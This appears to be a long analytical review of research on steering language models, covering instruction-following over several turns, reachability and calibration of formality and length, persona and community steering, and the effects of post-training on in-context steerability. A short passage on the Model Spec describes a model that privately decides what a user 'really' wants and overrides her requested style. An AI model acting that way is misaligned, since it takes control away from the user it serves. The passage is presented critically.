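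GPT-4.1 kept most of its lead over Llama-3.1-8B when instructions were spread over several turns. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 76 with complete instructions and 49 over several turns, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 43 and 25, so the lead shrank from 33 points to 24. The two models lost nearly the same share of their scores, and in that sense the researchers are right to emphasise that strong models get just as lost as weak ones. The models differ in general ability as well as in instruction-following, so this comparison can't show which of these differences helped GPT-4.1 keep its lead.

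### Whether models misread what users mean

The simulated user in these conversations never objects when the model makes a wrong assumption, whereas a real user often would. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the losses come from a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. They separate the two steps that a successful response requires:

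$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

Here $R$ is the response, $C$ is the conversation so far, and $I$ ranges over the things the user might want. $P(I \mid C)$ describes how the model infers the user's intent, and $P(R \mid I)$ describes how it carries out a given intent. Tests like IFEval mostly measure how well a model carries out an intent that the prompt makes clear.

Suppose a model infers the right intent 60% of the time and, when it does, carries it out correctly 95% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it succeeds in 57% of conversations. Raising execution to 99% would increase the success rate only to 59%, while raising inference to 80% would increase it to 76%. With these numbers, a developer could make real progress on instruction-following that users would barely notice.

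Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models can't close the gap. If a user leaves out a detail, the model falls back on what an average user would want. A larger model predicts this more accurately, which doesn't help someone who wants something else. The argument is convincing when the user never gives the detail and the model has to answer without asking a question. A model could get the missing detail by asking for it, though Liu and colleagues expect that users would find repeated questions unhelpful.

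The argument explains less about the split-instruction benchmark, because the user has supplied every detail by the end of each conversation. In one variation, the simulated user restated all the pieces in a final message. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same pieces in a fresh conversation. The final message was complete in both cases, so something earlier in the conversation must account for the remaining 14 points, most likely the model's own premature answers.

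Liu and colleagues address the problem by adding a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one explicit instruction and passes only that to the assistant. The mediator follows guidelines that another model writes by comparing failed conversations with complete prompts that succeeded. One guideline is to assume that a user who hasn't approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. Liu and colleagues report that the method recovers a substantial part of the loss across several models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

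This success fits either explanation, since the mediator both clarifies what the user wants and keeps earlier wrong answers out of the assistant's context. A user can get some of the same benefit by starting a new conversation and listing everything she has asked for so far. This uses the model's instruction-following well, but it works only once she has worked out what she wants.

### Instructions as evidence of what people want

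Developers have begun to distinguish instructions from intent in their guidelines. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions. The revised Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, so following them helps serve the user's goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

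Inferring intent can also make a model harder to steer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against both purely literal instruction-following and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. Similarly, if a user asks for an abrupt, ungrammatical paragraph and the model assumes she wants a polished one, she loses the control over style that literal instruction-following would have given her.

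The revised Spec also has new guidance on using past chats and memories, which could supply some of the details people leave out of their prompts. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to this history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the current request. A user who has always asked for short, informal replies should still be able to get a long, formal one.

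## Which targets can be reached by prompting at all

Vafa and colleagues took their goals from outputs a model had already produced, so every goal in their studies was attainable. A user may have a goal that no prompt she might write would reach. Rewording and retrying would then waste her time, and she would need a different model or a different way to steer. In control theory, the mathematics of directing systems such as aircraft and power grids, whether a system can be brought to a given goal is a question of reachability.

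*Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a language model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt almost always produces it. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested a much smaller target, the next token. Prompts of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the correct next token more than 97% of the time, and as few as four tokens could turn some of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. But a person might never think of the prompts that work, and control over a single token doesn't show that a prompt can set the tone of a whole paragraph.

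In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask which targets can be reached with prompts that a person might plausibly write, where the targets are measurable properties of a whole reply, such as its length or formality.

### A conversation as a controlled process

A conversation begins with a starting context $x_0$, such as a greeting. At each turn the user adds an input $u$ from a set of allowed inputs $U$, and the model replies with a text $x_t$. A measuring function $h$ turns that text into a value $y_t = h(x_t)$, such as its number of words. The reachable set contains every value the user can get from one starting context after $t$ turns:

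$$R(x_0, t) = \{\, y : \text{some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in U \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

The controllable set contains the values she can reach from nearly every starting context. If she tolerates failure from a fraction $\alpha$ of contexts, it is

$$C^{\alpha}_t = \{\, y : \Pr_{x_0}[\, y \in R(x_0, t)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha \,\}$$

In Cheng and colleagues' example, a conversation can start with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing. The allowed inputs are requests for a sentence of length 1 to 10. Suppose the user can get each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four openings, not necessarily the same three for each length. With $\alpha$ at 25%, those four lengths make up the controllable set. A length she could get only after "Hi" would be reachable from that opening but not controllable.

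Neither set records which request led to which length. A model that wrote three words when asked for eight, and eight when asked for three, would have the same reachable set as one that followed both requests. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat calibration, how closely the output matches the request, as a separate property.

### How many samples the estimate needs

Nobody can try every input, so the researchers estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the range of values into $N$ bins and disregard any bin that receives less than a share $p$ of the outputs. To find all the remaining bins with probability at least $1 - \delta$, they need $m$ samples, where

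$$m \;\ge\; \max\!\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta / N)}{\log(1 - p)}\right)$$

Suppose there are 10 bins, a 5% mass threshold ($p = 0.05$) and a 5% failure probability ($\delta = 0.05$). If a bin receives 5% of the outputs, one sample misses it with probability 0.95, and $m$ samples all miss it with probability $0.95^m$. The chance of missing at least one of the ten bins is therefore at most $10 \times 0.95^m$. This bound is 5.1% after 103 samples and 4.8% after 104, so the user needs 104 samples. The formula's other term is $N$ because landing in ten bins takes at least ten samples.

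Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on Google's Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 responses to approximate the true distribution of formality. They repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size. With 104 samples, the estimate met the guaranteed 95% reliability, though about 40 would have been enough.

Estimating the controllable set means repeating this for many starting contexts. The study used 61, and the reachable set has to be right for every one. If each were right 95% of the time, all 61 would be right only about 4% of the time. The study therefore used 204 samples per context, or 12,444 conversations for each model and prompt style.

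The bound requires no assumptions about how the model works, but it applies only to the chosen inputs, measuring function and starting contexts. If a value never appears in the samples, researchers can conclude that those inputs rarely produce it, but other prompts might. Even with the same inputs, a value that occurs in 2% of outputs has a 12% chance of not appearing in 104 samples.

The published procedure for estimating the controllable set is also stricter than the definition, because it keeps only values reached from every sampled context. In the sentence-length example, none of the four controllable lengths is reached from all four openings, so sampling those openings would leave an empty set. At the $\alpha$ of 10% used in the experiments, a value reachable from 95% of contexts counts as controllable, yet it has only about a 4% chance of being reached from all 61 sampled contexts.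 Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate has no false negatives, but this holds only when $\alpha$ is zero. Membership in the estimated set is therefore good evidence that a value is controllable, but a value may be excluded because it failed in a single context.

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a survey of control theory for generative models, describes a rule closer to the definition. The rule keeps each value that is reached from at least the required fraction of contexts.

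### Formality in three small models

The main experiment tested three models with three to four billion parameters each: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The starting contexts were conversation openings written by another model. The simulated user then asked for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0% and 100%, and a neural network scored the reply. If the score missed the target, the user said whether the story was too formal or too informal, repeated the target, gave the score and asked for another try, for up to five turns. In a second version, the first request also included five short examples, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality.

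Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B covered only 57%.

For Qwen and Gemma, a single turn with examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them, but for SmolLM3, feedback helped more. With feedback, the models often overshot the target instead of converging on it as the researchers had expected, and for Qwen and Gemma this was more visible when the prompt included examples. This is some evidence that a second request doesn't reliably correct the first reply, even when the user can say exactly how far off the text was. Chang and colleagues couldn't test this because their tests stopped after one reply.

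The researchers ran the same test on three other targets. The table gives the share of each range that the models covered after five turns, with examples in the prompt.

| Target | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 100% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

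A model's coverage of one target poorly predicts its coverage of another. Qwen3-4B covered all of the formality range but almost none of the word-length range, where it often defaulted to stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". The prompt may have made long words harder to produce, since it misstates the average word length of its example "Stop redistribution!" as 10 letters instead of 9.

SmolLM3-3B scored zero on even and odd numbers largely because of the strict rule, which removes a value if the model fails in even one of the 61 starting contexts. The model usually gave the right kind of number. When the researchers had the models sample their words at random instead of always choosing the likeliest, all three covered both even and odd numbers.

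Full coverage of the formality range is also less impressive than it sounds. In three Qwen3-4B conversations that the researchers print in full, the model picks the example nearest to the requested formality and changes a few words. Asked for 25.65% formality, it adapted the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", into a line about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%. After one correction, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%.

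In another conversation, the user asked for a story with a formality of 96.31%. The model first returned a pompous paraphrase of the instruction, which opened "Kindly undertake the task of composing a narrative". Its next four replies were all variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once". None of these is a story, so they would have failed a test of the whole instruction. But they count towards coverage because they scored above 99%, which is within the experiment's ten-point tolerance. Changing the formality of an existing text without losing its content is a harder task than this one.

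### Reaching a value and getting the value requested

A model can reach every value on a scale and still be useless to someone who wants a particular one. For example, a model that ignored the request and wrote each story at a random level of formality would eventually cover the whole range, but its stories would miss the target by a third of the scale on average.

When Cheng and colleagues asked two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, for images at different levels of colour saturation, both models covered the entire range, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. The researchers call these models theoretically controllable, but in practice a user would do about as well to leave saturation out of the prompt and generate images until she likes one.

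Their three measures of calibration distinguish different kinds of failure. Rank correlation measures whether higher requests produce higher outputs, linear correlation measures whether the output rises in proportion, and average error measures how far the output is from the request. Suppose a model with a formal bias responds to a request for formality $r$ with a text at $0.5 + 0.5r$. Both correlations are perfect, but the average error is 0.25 and the user can't get anything below 0.5. If she wants 0.7 and knows how the model behaves, she can ask for 0.4. She couldn't correct the image models this way, because their output hardly depends on the request.

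Instruction-following bears more directly on calibration than on coverage. Coverage requires only that a model produce each value often enough after some request, whereas calibration requires that it produce the value requested. Qwen3-4B had a low average error on formality once it had examples and feedback, with a median of 0.09 across starting contexts. Average error, like steering error, measures distance from the target, but along only one attribute.

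Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated on text length and on even and odd numbers but poorly calibrated on formality. Unlike a degree of formality, a character count is the kind of checkable rule that IFEval uses. One would expect this difference if skill with checkable rules carries over mainly to similar targets, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model and the study includes no instruction-following scores.

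### What changes with model size

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using formality requests without examples. Coverage kept rising up to the largest model. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. At 14 billion, the average error was still about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for text of random formality.

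Random text is a lenient baseline. A model that answered every request with a text of formality 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25, because requests spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. The 14-billion-parameter model's output did correlate with the request, but by average error alone, a user would have done as well with a model that always wrote in the same moderately formal style.

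How serious this error is depends on the number of turns, which the paper reports inconsistently. The main text and an axis label give five turns, but the figure's caption gives one. If the caption is right, 0.25 is the error of a first reply, which the user could still try to correct. If the text is right, it is the error that remains after up to four rounds of precise feedback.

Under either reading, examples seem to have mattered more than model size. With five examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09, while a model more than three times as large had an error of 0.25 without examples. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a median across starting contexts and the number of turns may differ. Still, a user who finds a model badly calibrated may gain more from adding examples to the prompt than from switching to a larger model.

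Size helped more consistently with the other targets. For text length, calibration and coverage both improved up to 14 billion parameters, although the largest gains again came among the smaller models. Control of average word length improved suddenly at 4 billion. Larger models were therefore easier to control in these tests, but how much easier depended on the target, and the only target that concerns style benefited least.

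### How far the results apply

These models are all small, and none is close to the best available in late 2026. The gains from size suggest that current leading models would cover more of each range, but the plateau in formality gives some reason to doubt that they would be equally well calibrated. Amo Alonso and Pavone's survey, which appeared ten months after GenCtrl, has no newer measurements of this kind. Its example is again Gemma3-4B, which covered barely half the formality range after five turns when the prompt contained no examples.

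*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tests feedback on commercial models, using a controller for length and readability with gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and deepseek-v3.2. The controller accepts any text between 10% shorter and 20% longer than the target length. One of the two tasks has only 38 samples per model, so the paper treats differences between models as descriptive. The separate task of mapping what a model can reach would need more samples, because with ten bins and a 5% threshold, the bound guarantees nothing at 38.

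The formality scores come from a trained network, and equal steps on its scale may not look equal to a reader. In one sentence, a woman checked her ticket and boarded a train. Qwen3-4B changed this to presenting her ticket and taking a seat on the train, which raised the score from 64% to 76%. Many readers would struggle to say which version is more formal. An average error of 0.25 could therefore be obvious to readers in one part of the scale and trivial in another.

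The simulated user also has very little freedom. It chooses one number at the start, and everything else it says comes from a template. A real user could ask for contractions and slang, paste in a letter whose tone she likes, or describe her intended reader. Cheng and colleagues verified that the requested formality values were reachable with some input, and checked the two extremes by hand. When their procedure marks part of the range as not controllable, the template may be the cause.

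Gemma3-4B covered about half the range with plain requests and all of it once the prompt included five examples. This result is a counterexample to Amo Alonso and Pavone's claim that such a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution".

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, activation steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt can produce. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of internal states, and adding a vector almost always produces a state outside that set. But different internal states can lead to the same text, and very different texts can be equally formal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that activation steering can reach a level of formality, or any other output value, that prompting can't.

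These experiments differ most from ordinary use in that they control one attribute at a time. Chang and colleagues' goal-space has four axes. Ten bins on each axis give 10,000 combinations, so each combination would receive only 0.01% of outputs even if they were spread evenly. Setting $p$ that low raises the requirement from 104 samples to about 122,000 for a single starting context. Cheng and colleagues point out that attributes usually move together, so a model reaches far fewer combinations and the true requirement is lower. But that link between attributes is the obstacle for a user who wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. Amo Alonso and Pavone name certifying several correlated attributes jointly as the natural next step.

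## Steering toward particular people, communities and viewpoints

Some requests have no scale like the formality scores that Cheng and colleagues used. When a user pastes in her old emails as a guide to her style, the model has to infer from them that she skips the greeting and apologises for late replies, then write that way even if it normally opens with "I hope this email finds you well".

Sorensen and colleagues contrast this kind of in-context steerability with capability elicitation, which uses examples in the prompt to draw out an ability the model already has. Before developers trained models to follow instructions, people often had to show a base model a few labelled film reviews to get it to label another reliably. The model could already distinguish praise from criticism, and the examples showed which task to do. The user's emails, by contrast, contain information about her that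 the model doesn't have.

They compare in-context steerability to Bayesian reasoning. The model starts with some expectation about what kind of writer $s$ it is dealing with, and each example $x_i$ should shift that expectation:

$$P(s \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\propto\; P(s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid s)$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of writer, plain and effusive, and a plain writer is four times as likely as an effusive one to write each email. If the model starts at even odds, three emails move the odds to 64 to 1 in favour of a plain writer. If it starts at 99 to 1 in favour of an effusive writer, the same three emails still leave about a 61% probability that the writer is effusive. A model with a strong enough starting bias can therefore interpret the examples correctly and still write an email in the wrong style.

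An IFEval prompt states each requirement outright, so the model doesn't need to make this inference. A prompt that steers toward a person or group may state the target, show examples of it, or leave the model to find it in background information, and each of these requires something different of the model.

### Stating a persona as a list of principles

Miehling and colleagues' prompts state the target almost as directly as IFEval's do. They took statements from an Anthropic dataset covering traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. To make a model more conscientious, they told it to abide by a list of principles, such as the importance of doing a thorough job. They then asked it whether it would make other statements, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks. Some of these statements expressed the trait and others its opposite, so a model gained little by tending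 to answer yes.

The answers give an estimate of how likely the model is to respond in line with the trait, in the form of a probability distribution. Write $p$ for this distribution without steering and $p_k^+$ for the distribution after $k$ principles. The distributions $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ are what the researchers would get if every answer expressed the trait or its opposite. The steerability index for the positive direction is

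$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat p^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+, \hat p^-)}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. The index is positive if the prompt moved the model toward the trait and negative if it moved the model away. A matching index covers the opposite direction.

A simplified example, with each distribution reduced to a single number between 0 and 1, shows how the index behaves. A model starts at 0.8 on agreeableness. Principles in favour of agreeableness raise it to 0.9, an index of 0.1, and principles against it lower it to 0.5, an index of 0.3. The model covered more of the available range when it became more agreeable (half of 0.2) than when it became less agreeable (three eighths of 0.8), yet the index makes the model look easier to make disagreeable. A low index can therefore mean that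 the model resisted the prompt or that it was already close to the target.

Miehling and colleagues plotted the index against the number of principles in the prompt. The curves for stronger models levelled off early, so adding to a persona's description soon has little further effect on them. These models also tended to be more steerable overall. Miehling and colleagues still conclude that many models have limited steerability, because their baseline behaviour is skewed and they move further in one direction than the other on many traits.

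This test is close to a test of instruction-following, since the principles are instructions and the questions cover much the same attitudes in other words. That may be why persona shift and IFEval scores rose together in the five models that Dong and colleagues tested. The test also relies on a model's self-reports, so it can't show whether a model that describes itself as thorough does thorough work.

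It can't detect side effects either, because each statement has a label for only one trait. A prompt that made a model more conscientious and less agreeable would look the same as one that changed only conscientiousness. Miehling and colleagues cite an earlier study of people's opinions in which models were harder to steer toward personas with statistically unlikely combinations of traits. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in text rewriting.

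### Answering as members of a Reddit community would

Steer-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, uses the views of real communities instead of general traits. It covers 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as those for parents and for people who don't want children, or for keto dieters and for vegans. For each topic that both forums in a pair discuss, the researchers gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each forum, without the forums' names. GPT-4o then wrote questions that the two forums' members would answer differently, along with each side's answers. The benchmark has 5,552 four-option multiple-choice questions, plus open questions with short answers that can go into a prompt as examples.

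The best of 13 models chose the community's answer about 65% of the time. If the two communities' answers always differ, a model that gives both the same answer can be right at most half the time. So the best model did adapt to the community, but far from perfectly.

Chen and colleagues compare the models' 65% with 81% for human experts, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The only number matching the 81% in their account of the human study is a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 between the pooled answers of four annotators and GPT-4o's answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so with two equally likely options, 0.815 would correspond to about 91% raw agreement. Correcting the models' 65% for chance in the same way, with four options, gives about 0.53.

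That makes the gap look larger, but the humans had an easier task. They chose between two options instead of four, and the researchers left out answers about communities an annotator didn't know. People who know a community probably do predict its views better than these models, but the study doesn't show by how much.

The experiments with different prompts are more informative about steering. Nearly all the models did better with 12 examples of the community's answers on the same topic than with no context or with examples on other topics. Adding the forum's name helped the Qwen and Llama models further. The two Claude models did best with the name alone, perhaps because they had already learned a lot about these forums. If so, their scores partly reflect capability elicitation, because the name only indicates which existing knowledge to use.

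The on-topic examples also give a model more help than a user's own examples normally would. In each reply, GPT-4o wrote two multiple-choice questions and three of the topic's 12 examples from the same comments. A model may therefore be able to answer some test questions by reading the examples closely, without inferring anything about the community.

Larger models were generally better at this. With examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 34.0% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 55.5% for one with 8 billion, and Qwen-2.5-14B reached 60.7%. In most domains, accuracy for the Qwen models improved with size up to 32 billion parameters, then levelled off or got slightly worse at 72 billion. On abortion, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 81.2%, while the smallest Llama model scored 28.1%, barely better than guessing.

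Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini beat several larger open models, so size was not the only influence. Nearly all the models did well on diet and religion and worse on music and technology, where the communities differ more in taste than in ideology. It may therefore be harder to steer a model to pick up a user's taste than to argue for a well-known position.

All 13 models had already been through instruction tuning, so Steer-Bench can't show whether that training helped. Testing that requires base models as well.

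### Base models and tuned versions on the Spectrum Suite

Sorensen and colleagues made this comparison with the Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many tasks, the model predicts one person's answers, such as their survey responses, film ratings or judgements about which comments are hateful. In others, it produces more texts of the same kind, such as haikus, or more draws from a random process, such as tosses of a biased coin.

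Each task starts with a short description, followed by a series of examples. The model has to predict every example from the description and the examples before it. On a survey task, it might see how someone answered five questions and then predict the sixth answer. The researchers scored each prediction $y_k$ in two ways. Accuracy, for tasks with a fixed set of options, is how often the model's most likely answer is correct. Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the true answer:

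$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y_k \mid \text{description}, y_0, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

They tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, each as a base model and as the developer's finished chat model. They call the chat models "instruction-tuned", but these have been through all of post-training, including preference optimisation or other reinforcement learning.

Accuracy was significantly lower in the tuned model than in the base model in 35 of 76 comparisons, significantly higher in 7, and not significantly different in 33, which leaves one comparison unaccounted for. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot response a particular person would prefer, which is close to what developers train chat models for. Chance alone would produce about four significant changes at the usual 5% threshold, so it can't explain the 35 falls.

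The researchers repeated the experiment on eight tests of general ability, such as MMLU and the science questions in GPQA, again with examples in the prompt. Scores rose in 8 of 24 comparisons, did not change significantly in 13 and fell in 2. This control checks whether tuned models might simply have trouble with prompts made up of many examples, in which case their scores should have fallen here too.

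The losses changed much more. On tasks with fixed options, the tuned model had a higher loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, the tuned model's loss was higher in 11 comparisons, about the same in 11 and lower in 3. On free-text tasks, the tuned models had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons across the three families and a lower loss in 2.

To avoid putting the tuned models at a disadvantage, the researchers tried each one with three prompt formats and reported the best result, while the base models had only one format. The first was the plain layout that the base models used. The second turned the examples into earlier turns of a chat, and the third also explained that the task was to imitate a process that might be random. A poor choice of prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

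The safeguards did not account for reasoning, because the researchers left Qwen3's reasoning section empty in the chat formats, so the model had to answer immediately. Reasoning helped models override their habits on Inverse IFEval, and it might also help a model infer what kind of person gave a set of five survey answers.

### Why loss rose so much more than accuracy

Loss penalises overconfidence as well as poor steering. Suppose two models predict a person's answers to yes-or-no questions, and both are right 70% of the time. The first always gives its choice a probability of 70%, for an average loss of 0.61. The second always gives its choice 99%, for an average loss of 1.39. The second model's loss is more than twice as high, even though it is just as good at picking this person's answers.

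The Spectrum results look very similar. The table shows how each model changed from its base version to its tuned version. The middle columns cover predictions of individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Survey accuracy (%) | Survey loss | Survey calibration error | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
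| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1 → 40.4 | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.015 → 0.223 | 43.6 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.020 → 0.191 | 72.6 → 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 → 39.4 | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.012 → 0.024 | 29.6 → 79.3 |

Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but its loss nearly tripled, to 4.10. A model that spread its probability evenly over 60 options would have the same loss. The tuned Gemma's loss is this high, even though it chooses correctly 40% of the time, because it gives the true answer almost no probability when it is wrong.

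On the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues set aside as a final test, accuracy across the three families averages 42.6% for the base models and 42.7% for the tuned ones. The fall in accuracy therefore comes mainly from the rest of the suite. On these five tasks, a user who only wants the model's best guess would lose no accuracy on average by choosing the tuned version.

Overconfidence can still matter when steering a model. If a user asks for ten replies that a particular customer might send, a model that puts 99% probability on one reply will give nearly the same reply ten times. A model that is overconfident in its first guess may also need more examples before its answer changes. But the published scores average over prompts with different numbers of examples, so they don't distinguish a model that starts with a worse guess from one that learns more slowly. Comparing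 how fast the two versions improve with each added example would be a more direct test of steerability.

The same overconfidence appears when the target is a whole group. Sorensen and colleagues described a population or a random process to models and asked how the answers would be distributed, using surveys from different countries for one task. In 20 of 21 comparisons, the tuned model's distribution was further from the true one than the untuned model's. The exception was Llama, which improved with tuning on a task about drawing from an urn. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that tuned models describe divided groups as too uniform.

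However, the researchers first discarded any probability that a model gave to invalid answers, even though a user would see those answers. For the base models, about half of the probability was discarded. In a separate set of 22 writing tasks with many correct answers, the tuned models produced a valid output more than 70% of the time from a description alone, and the base models less than 20% of the time. The base models' valid outputs were much more varied. Post-training therefore made it easier to get a valid answer with a simple request, but harder to get the full range of valid answers.

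### Whether instruction tuning causes the drop

The two models in each pair share the same base training, so the differences between them must come mostly from post-training. This is good evidence that post-training as a whole reduced performance on these tasks. It doesn't show that instruction tuning was responsible, because the finished models also went through other stages and the researchers didn't test checkpoints in between. They suggest doing so in future work.

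The differences between families count against a simple tradeoff with instruction-following. Llama gained almost 50 points on IFEval, the most of the three, but its loss barely changed on the survey task and rose in fewer than half of the comparisons overall. Qwen gained only 14.5 points, and its loss rose every time. If learning to follow instructions made models overconfident, we would expect Llama's loss to have risen more than Qwen's. Three families are too few to identify the cause, and Qwen's gain was small partly because its base model could already follow instructions. But Llama's results show that a model can gain a lot on IFEval with little increase in overconfidence.

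However, Llama's accuracy on the survey task fell by 2.2 points, slightly more than that of the other two. So its milder result is mainly about confidence, and whatever made its best guesses worse on this task may be a separate problem.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations but leave investigating them to later work. Post-training may give models such strong expectations that examples can't override them, as with the model that starts at 99 to 1. Developers may optimise too heavily for tasks with a single right answer, which reward certainty. Or the models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks.

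In another experiment relevant to the second explanation, they trained some copies of base models on 3,900 sequences made only of tasks with a correct answer, and other copies on the same number of sequences from the Spectrum Suite. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, both sets had the same average loss, which was lower than the original base models' loss. Training on single-answer tasks therefore doesn't have to damage in-context steerability. But this was a small amount of supervised training, and each sequence contained several examples, which may have protected the ability. The result doesn't rule out harm from long reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

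The same research team's method, Spectrum Tuning, trains base models on part of the suite and mostly preserves or improves their scores on new tasks, so further training does not by itself explain the decline. Researchers would need controlled training runs to find out which part of ordinary post-training causes it. The models tested were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and current leading models may behave differently.

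### Traits that the task never mentions

In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their benchmark puts each trait in a long profile of an invented person, along with hundreds of other details. The model must then act as that person in an everyday task that never mentions the trait. For example, a model whose profile includes a vegan diet may have to order dinner. It passes if everything it orders is plant-based, regardless of what it writes about its choices.

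The 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits and four settings: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop application. In the chat, the other party tries to talk the model out of its persona, for instance by suggesting salmon for just one night. Programs carry out 78.5% of the checks, and a judge model handles the rest.

Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%. The lowest score was 50.5%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best current models can therefore usually act on a persona without a reminder. This is easier in one respect than predicting a stranger's survey answers, because the model doesn't have to infer an unfamiliar pattern from examples. If the persona is vegan, for instance, any of these models can describe what a vegan eats, so it only has to identify when that detail is relevant.

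A model that passed a scenario in one setting didn't always pass it in another. Huang and colleagues gave six OpenAI models 140 scenarios in all four settings, with the same profile each time. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the scenarios in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of the previous generation, passed 37.9% in all four.

Much of this drop arises because Astra has to pass the same scenario in all four settings. If its results in those settings were independent, it would pass all four about 52% of the time, so 64.3% is more consistent than chance. Random variation also contributes. When the researchers ran two other GPT-6 models three times on identical tasks, any two runs agreed on between 74% and 92% of outcomes, depending on the model and the setting. Still, a model that describes a persona correctly in a questionnaire may not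 act on it. Of the 119 scenarios Astra passed as a questionnaire, it failed 17 in the desktop application.

Some failures clearly came from what the model chose rather than from difficulty using the software. In one task, the model had to choose apps for a new device to suit a profile of someone sceptical of social media. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both completed the setup but installed apps for sharing photos and public posts. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol passed by choosing a private notes app and a weather app.

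Huang and colleagues argue from such cases that acting in persona is largely independent of general competence, but their own results suggest a closer link. Within both OpenAI generations, the more capable model scored higher. GPT-6 Luna scored 59.8%, Sol 76.0% and Astra 82.1%. Competence doesn't fully explain the scores, though, since Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Astra at about a tenth of the cost per task.

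Successive versions of the same model also improved, mostly on tasks that tested several traits at once. From Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5, the pass rate on those tasks rose from 64.7% to 80.9%, while the pass rate on tasks with one trait barely changed (85.4% and 85.0%). Yang and colleagues found that models were similarly weak at following instructions when a prompt listed many requirements. Getting better at meeting many requirements at once could plausibly improve both steerability and instruction-following, but Huang and colleagues report no instruction-following scores that would test this.

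They present the benchmark as a test of implied traits, unlike tests that state the wanted behaviour in the prompt. But they didn't run the same tasks with the trait stated, so the published scores can't distinguish between missing an implication and failing to follow a plain instruction. If a model that puts meat in the basket stopped doing so when the task said "remember that you are vegan", the problem would be a missed implication, and better instruction-following would do little to fix it. If the model still ordered meat, it would be failing to follow a plain instruction.

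## What one-sided fine-tuning and preference optimisation do to steerability

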